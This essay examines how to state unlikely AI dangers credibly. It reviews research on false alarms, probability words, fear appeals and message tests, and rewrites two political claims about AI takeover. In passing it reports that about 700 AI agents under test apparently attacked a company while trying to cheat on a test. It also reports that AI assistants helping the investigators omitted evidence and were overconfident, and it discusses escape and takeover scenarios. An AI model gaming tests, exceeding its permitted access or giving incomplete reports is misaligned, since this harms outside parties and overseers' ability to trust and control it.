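On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

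Only a few governments and companies can check the discovery, because the methods are secret. Such secrecy is normally a reason for doubt, and when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, researchers complained that they couldn't check its results. But publishing these methods could have helped attackers, and the companies gave them to people able to judge them. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, after a briefing from the United States, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use. The agency saw no immediate threat. Its confirmation is not fully independent, because it learned of the discovery through the US government, but it had no commercial interest in the claim.

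The warning also differs from Amodei's forecast about the internet because the companies reported something their models had already found, while he predicted what a future swarm of agents might do. Governments had also been recommending the remedy for other reasons. On 2 December the US National Security Agency had urged the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. Hurrying makes sense even without an immediate threat, because an intruder can copy encrypted messages today and read them once a practical attack exists. That two companies found weaknesses separately suggests others may find them too, so secrecy will probably help only for a limited time.

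The calm wording did not prevent alarm everywhere. The Record accurately reported in its headline that the British agency had confirmed a "new encryption threat", but the phrase "no immediate threat" appeared only in the article. The news site Bloomingbit reported that Bitcoin's price fell sharply. It also relayed a Financial Times report that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance. That was useful news for banks, but Bitcoin uses a different kind of cryptography to prove who owns the coins. Because no algorithms had been named, Bitcoin owners could not tell whether the weakness affected them, and some evidently sold before finding out.

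## How to state an unlikely danger credibly

Even calm wording can't guarantee how an audience will respond, as the reaction to December's cryptography warning shows. But researchers have measured what happens when speakers raise false alarms, use vague words for probability, admit uncertainty or frighten people. They mostly studied weather, climate change and health, where people can eventually compare many warnings with what happened, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

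### False alarms

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter tested whether American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 caused more casualties in areas with a higher false alarm ratio, the share of tornado warnings that no tornado followed. Where that ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12 to 29% more people and injured 14 to 32% more, other things being equal.

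Areas differ in many ways, so this comparison can't prove that disbelief caused the extra deaths. But *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019), which surveyed 4,162 residents of the south-eastern United States, found that a county's record of false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter. Lim and colleagues put the national share of false alarms at 75%, but residents thought warnings were more accurate than that, and their impressions did not track their own county's record. The survey relied on what residents reported about themselves, however, while Simmons and Sutter counted casualties.

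LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, tested the cry wolf effect in a laboratory. Participants decided each night whether to salt a town's roads, and paid a large penalty if they left the roads untreated and the temperature fell below freezing. They received advice from a computer program whose false alarm rate the researchers varied. More false alarms made people less willing to follow the advice, but the effect was moderate, and a slightly lower rate made no significant difference. Telling participants the probability of freezing improved their compliance and their decisions.

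*Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* describes a similar experiment that helps explain why. A flat recommendation implies certainty, so it loses more credibility when nothing happens. Forecasts that combined a probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each. Explaining how the forecasters turned risks into recommendations did not seem to substitute for giving the probability.

People in these experiments saw how every forecast turned out, so they could learn how far to trust a 30% chance of frost. Nobody can learn that way about extinction. The findings apply better to smaller events, such as break-ins by AI agents, which may happen often enough for a speaker to build a track record. The tornado surveys also suggest that people may misremember that record. Critics of AI companies, for example, remember GPT-2 as a bigger false alarm than it was.

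Avoiding false alarms also has drawbacks. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters had begun to require stronger evidence before issuing a warning. They raised fewer false alarms but missed more tornadoes and gave people less time to take cover. Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms still had merit. If a disaster can happen only once, missing it is much worse than a false alarm, so even an excellent forecaster should sometimes warn of things that probably won't happen. Listeners will forgive a false alarm more easily if the forecaster said at the time that the disaster was unlikely.

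### Probability words and ranges

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate science for governments, gives its probability words fixed meanings. "Likely" means at least 66%, and "very unlikely" means at most 10%. The psychologist David Budescu and his colleagues asked people in 24 countries what they took such words to mean. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, only 27% of about 10,000 people understood them as the IPCC intended, and 40% did when the numbers were also shown. Readers underestimated high probabilities and overestimated low ones. In an earlier American experiment, Budescu's team found that people's politics and views on climate also affected their answers.

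This research applies well to AI risk, because readers can misunderstand "unlikely" whether or not the event has ever happened. If a speaker calls an AI takeover "very unlikely", people may think it is more probable than the speaker does. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to print numbers beside its probability terms and to give a narrower range when the evidence allows, such as "likely (65%–75%)".

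However, the IPCC's scale is too coarse for AI takeover. Its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%. It would describe both the 0.43% chance in the invented five-step scenario and a chance of one in a million, which is about 4,300 times smaller. A writer can avoid this problem by giving the number instead, as in "one in 230".

Experts on AI often use words even vaguer than the IPCC's. On 10 September 2026, Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* quoted Paul Christiano as seeing "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". One reader might take that to mean a 2% chance within five years, and another a 30% chance within one year. Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and people to make it safe, so his change of mind was informative, but readers can't tell from his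 words how much his view had changed.

Speakers may prefer vague words because they fear that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) describes five experiments, with 5,780 people in total, that tested whether this happens. One of them ran on the BBC News website. Participants saw figures on subjects such as migration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was stated in words rather than as a numerical range.

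Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues ran a similar test on Covid-19 figures with 10,519 people in several countries (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, 2021). Giving a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the figure but not in the people who provided it. The result was much the same in a further experiment on estimates of future figures.

*Paper Summary*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes from the 2020 paper that it is fine to give the public uncertain numbers. This advice is reasonable for a count like the roughly 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face. It is less certain for the probability of extinction, because a range around somebody's p(doom) is itself a guess, whereas statisticians calculate the range around a migration figure from data. The experiments also mostly used sources that people had no strong reason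 to distrust, but the Quinnipiac poll found that most Americans distrust the heads of AI companies.

### Fear and something to do

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 groups, 27,372 people in all, in studies mostly about health. Frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions or behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, so the average person who received one was more persuaded than about 61% of those who did not. The effect was 0.43 when the message also described something effective that people could do, and 0.21 when it did not. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which frightening people backfired.

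*Threatening communication* applied stricter standards and so reached a more cautious conclusion. It included only six experiments, all of which varied the threat and the advice separately and then measured what people did. In those experiments, a threat changed people's behavior only if they believed they could do something useful about it. Six experiments can't settle whether fear alone has any effect, but both reviews support giving people something to do about the threat.

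This is the hardest finding to apply to AI, because a frightened voter cannot act on the danger directly, as a smoker can by quitting. But the voter can ask a senator to support a particular bill. That is a one-time action, and the 2015 review found that fear worked better for such actions than for habits people must keep up. The 2023 statement on extinction suggested no such action to its readers. A speaker who does suggest one must be honest about how much it can achieve, because implying that one phone call will save humanity is also an exaggeration.

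These effects also measure how persuasive a message is, not whether it is accurate. A fabricated danger can frighten people as effectively as a real one, so a message's effectiveness does not justify it.

### Tests of AI messages

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women who turned dials to register their reactions as they listened to a script. In late July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei did. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three executives with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, which most participants had not heard about. Many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect".

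The incident may well explain the difference, but Engagious also changed the script. The August version replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it dehumanises them, and acknowledged that the danger sounded like a Hollywood film. There was no control group, and the summary gives no figures for the size of the effect.

Engagious wrote that participants stopped seeing future catastrophes as implausible once they heard about the attack. In the five-step example, though, the chance that all five steps happen stays below 1% even after an escape to outside systems. The most persuasive message may therefore lead people to conclude more than the evidence supports, unless the speaker explains which steps haven't happened.

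Appeals to authority also did badly in an earlier poll, an informal 2024 survey of about 570 Americans described in AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. Most participants gave their p(doom), read one of eleven short arguments and gave it again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The argument from expert opinion did worst. Arguments about familiar human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about dangerous new agents.

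A reader suggested that the argument citing experts did poorly because it included their estimate of the chance of extinction, about 5%, when the median participant had started at 11%. Some people may have lowered their estimates towards the experts' figure. Giving an honest number can reassure an audience that was already more worried than the speaker.

The poll's data are very noisy. Participants rated a decoy argument, that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, as the third most compelling of the eleven reasons to think that AI threatens humanity.

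*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more careful experiment, run with 815 Americans between January and May 2026. Of these, 718 read neutral articles about AI, in versions with or without human-like language. For example, one version referred to how models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other to the mechanisms behind them. The wording made little or no difference to most opinions. This is mildly reassuring about words such as "think", but the experiment didn't test "rogue", and one reading session can't show the effect of years of such language.

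The other 97 people read what the researchers called a "Doomsday" packet, three unedited articles about severe risks from AI. Afterwards they thought worse of AI's effect on society. They also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, though the questions about testing differed before and after, which may explain some of the change. It was unclear whether their fear of losing control of AI changed.

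Given the research on fear, the drop in confidence matters because a warning that convinces people that safety tests don't work takes away something useful they could have asked for. Testing is one of the main remedies campaigners want. A speaker could instead explain what past tests missed and what a better one would catch.

Two smaller tests found larger shifts among people who had chosen to pay attention. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median risk estimate among 89 people at a Harvard book talk rose from 50% to 70%, and that newcomers moved most. People who attend a talk about AI risk aren't typical voters, as their starting figure of 50% suggests. In a pilot study by Wilson, 56% of participants said they had become moderately or much more supportive of federal regulation after reading a three-minute explanation of superintelligence.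 Such self-reports are weak evidence, because participants can easily guess what the researcher hopes to hear.

Explaining what AI is may also prevent some confusion. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends ways of talking about AI that the institute tested in surveys, focus groups and interviews. Its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) reports that the two most effective definitions helped people understand that AI detects patterns in data, and made them less inclined to think of it as conscious. Across the definitions, only 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. Still, someone warning about escaped agents could include such a definition early, before an opponent replies that software isn't sentient.

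None of these tests followed people long enough to see what happens when they learn that a message was exaggerated. That is the main question for a speaker who wants people to listen the next time.

### Should anyone publish a p(doom)?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not rely on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. There is no record of past extinctions by AI and no accepted theory for predicting one, so estimates of its probability can rest only on personal judgement.

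People also can't easily find out whose judgement is good, because a forecaster who consistently treats one-in-10,000 events as one-in-100 events will lose hardly any points in a forecasting contest. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2022 tournament in which the median superforecaster put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 0.38% and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Months of discussion did little to bring the two groups' estimates closer.

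Estimates of the danger from AI vary widely between experts and can depend on how people are asked. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 99%, with Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. In AI Impacts' survey of the public, people gave noticeably lower figures when they chose from buttons marked with ranges than when they typed a number or moved a slider. Survey questions can also influence the debate. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined to answer a survey of researchers because he thought its questions promoted the idea that AI threatens human existence.

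People usually reply that those who refuse to give a number make the same judgement without showing it. A few months before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued in *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024) that people who avoid numbers have to fall back on words like "likely", which express the same kind of judgement less clearly. A legislature cannot avoid the judgement either, because it has to decide whether to pass a bill.

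A hypothetical example shows how much of this reply is right. Suppose a policy would cut the chance of a disaster by a tenth, and the disaster would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output. The table compares the policy's cost with its value at each of the tournament's two medians.

| Cost of the policy | Lowest chance of disaster that justifies it | At 0.38% | At 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
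| $10 billion | 0.1% | Worth it | Worth it |
| $100 billion | 1% | Not worth it | Worth it |
| $1 trillion | 10% | Not worth it | Not worth it |

The superforecasters and the experts disagree only about the middle policy. Anyone who rejects the cheapest policy because "nobody knows the probability" is acting as if the chance were below 0.1%, unless they doubt the policy would work. This supports the people who want numerical estimates. But the cheapest policy is justified under either estimate, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that make sense under many beliefs.

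The $100 trillion figure also works out to only $12,500 for each of the world's eight billion people. If the loss were ten times as large, even the trillion-dollar policy would be worth it at 3%. The greater the imagined harm, the more a very expensive decision depends on a probability that nobody can check, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest for drastic measures.

It therefore makes sense to publish estimates but not to write anyone's p(doom) into law. An estimate is more useful if it comes with the exact question, a date, a range and a figure for each step, because critics can then dispute the step they doubt. Forecasts of nearer events are better still. Any estimate of the chance that an agent will break into an outside company within a year is also partly a guess, but after a year people can check whether a break-in happened.

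### Extinction first, or jobs and children?

Campaigners who think AI could kill everyone disagree about whether to open with that claim. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for starting with nearer harms. They think people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay little attention to dangers that seem unrelated to their own lives.

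Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction scored lowest. They also point to online searches for "AI regulation", which stayed near zero until August 2025, when news reports linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides.

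The ranking is good evidence about which subject gets attention first, and it fits Jain's June finding that few voters put AI among their top issues. It doesn't show that talk of extinction puts people off, because when people must choose between messages, one has to come last even if they find all 18 persuasive. The test didn't measure what people believed or whether they later signed or wrote anything. The claim about death is also hard to reconcile with Tannenbaum and colleagues' finding that fear did not backfire, and Trippenbach and colleagues admit that nobody has directly tested these psychological theories on AI messages.

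Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the "AI Safety" Community*, takes the opposite view. His organisation, ControlAI, advertises to the public, sends unsolicited emails to politicians, and talks openly about extinction. He reports that it briefed more than 150 British lawmakers in little over a year and that 112 of them supported its campaign, which also calls for binding regulation. He writes that those who had advised the group to focus on current issues were wrong.

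His figures show that a politician can publicly support such a campaign without apparent embarrassment. But nobody briefed a similar group of lawmakers about jobs or children, so the figures can't show whether opening with extinction works better than opening with one of those. Lawmakers who agree to a meeting may also be more sympathetic than those who ignore the email.

Both sides could be right about their own audiences. A lawmaker may give a campaigner half an hour, long enough to explain several steps, while someone scrolling past a video may give it ten seconds. Some groups have still taken the extinction message to video audiences. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes an event in Berkeley, California, where people who usually made videos about romance novels or tech tips learned how to warn their followers that rogue AI could wipe out humanity.

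Starting with jobs or children is risky too, because politicians may fix only the problem they heard about. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that anger over chatbots and suicide will lead to independent audits and safety tests, which could also catch more dangerous behaviour. They concede that it might lead only to age limits, which would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. A campaigner who worries mainly about extinction but talks only about children is also hiding a motive, and opponents who discover this will have good reason to complain.

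Engagious recommends that speakers first discuss jobs, data centres and children, then the Hugging Face attack, then possible catastrophes, and finally specific rules. Participants in its focus groups supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried about catastrophe, and conservatives preferred specific measures to "more regulation". The order also makes sense without the focus group results, because it starts with the harms that have the best evidence and ends with something people can do. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, extinction headlines did not seem to make people care less about present harms, so a speaker can probably mention both.

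The summer's escapes have also left less need to choose between warning about present harms and warning about loss of control. An attack by AI agents on a real company is an example of the first and evidence about the second.

### Two claims rewritten

Suppose a senator sponsoring a bill to make AI companies report incidents says, "1,200 AIs escaped and hacked a company." The
 claim is short and alarming, but the number is wrong. The senator's probabilities are invented for this example.

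> In July, about 700 AI agents took part in an attack on a company called Hugging Face. OpenAI was testing them and had meant to keep them offline. It stopped them within about a day of understanding what they had done. Most seem to have been trying to cheat on a test, so I think other companies' agents might do the same. I'd guess there's about a 50% chance of another attack this large by the end of 2027, and well under a 1% chance of one that nobody can stop. I'm sponsoring a bill on this, so it helps me if you're worried. If outside inspectors found no new cases for a year, I'd halve the first figure. If agents survived a serious attempt to remove them from a sealed test network, I'd raise the second.

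The revised statement lowers the number from 1,200 to about 700, because 1,200 is the number of agents that used the message board. It needs the word "about" because, as MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes, the AI systems that helped the investigators repeatedly left out evidence and were overconfident. The revision also removes the image of programs loose in the world and tells listeners that OpenAI could stop the attack.

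The phrase "well under 1%" is the most politically risky, because an opponent can quote it alone under a headline about a senator who admits that takeover is unlikely. AI Impacts' first small poll suggests that such concessions can matter. When each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their estimate of the danger and seven raised it. The senator could follow the concession immediately by explaining why a 50% chance of another large attack is reason enough for the bill. Nobody seems to have tested how much of the lost persuasiveness that would restore.

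The full statement is also far too long for a television clip. A shorter version could be, "About 700 AI agents attacked a company in July, and their developer took days to notice. My bill would make companies report that." It leaves out the forecasts and what would change the senator's mind, but it doesn't imply a forecast that the senator can't defend. It probably loses little force, because the developer's delay in noticing the attack is alarming enough.

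The statement "AI takeover is a hoax" needs more revision because it claims both that there is no danger and that the people warning of it are lying. Suppose the speaker is an investor in AI companies who believes there is no danger but has no evidence that anyone is lying. Again, the probability is invented.

> AI agents attacked a company in July, but they ran on their developer's computers, and the developer switched them off. As far as anyone knows, no AI system has kept running despite a serious attempt to stop it. I expect defenders to stay ahead. I'd put the chance that AI takes permanent control from people by the end of 2035 at about one in 1,000, though that's a guess. I invest in AI companies, and strict rules would cost me money. I'd raise my estimate a lot if agents survived for a month in a sealed test network while a professional team tried to remove them.

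The investor gives up much more in this rewrite than the senator does in the first. The new version drops the word "hoax", which gave listeners somebody to be angry with. The investor now begins by admitting that something happened and later discloses a financial interest. Opponents can also use the investor's number. If a takeover killed everyone, one chance in 1,000 would mean eight million deaths in expectation, which is hard to dismiss as nothing to worry about.

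This leaves a real argument about where agents run and who can switch them off, which was missing from the slogan. It can also be short: "Those agents needed their developer's computers, and the developer switched them off. I'll worry when one survives a real attempt to remove it." An investor who has evidence that executives are lying can present it separately.

The senator and the investor both say that a test on a sealed network could change their minds. A government could pay for that test without first deciding which of them is right. The two would need to agree beforehand on how long the agents must survive and how hard the defenders must try, or each could explain away an unwelcome result. Changing position after the test might also be politically damaging, since a politician who does so can expect opponents to call it a U-turn.
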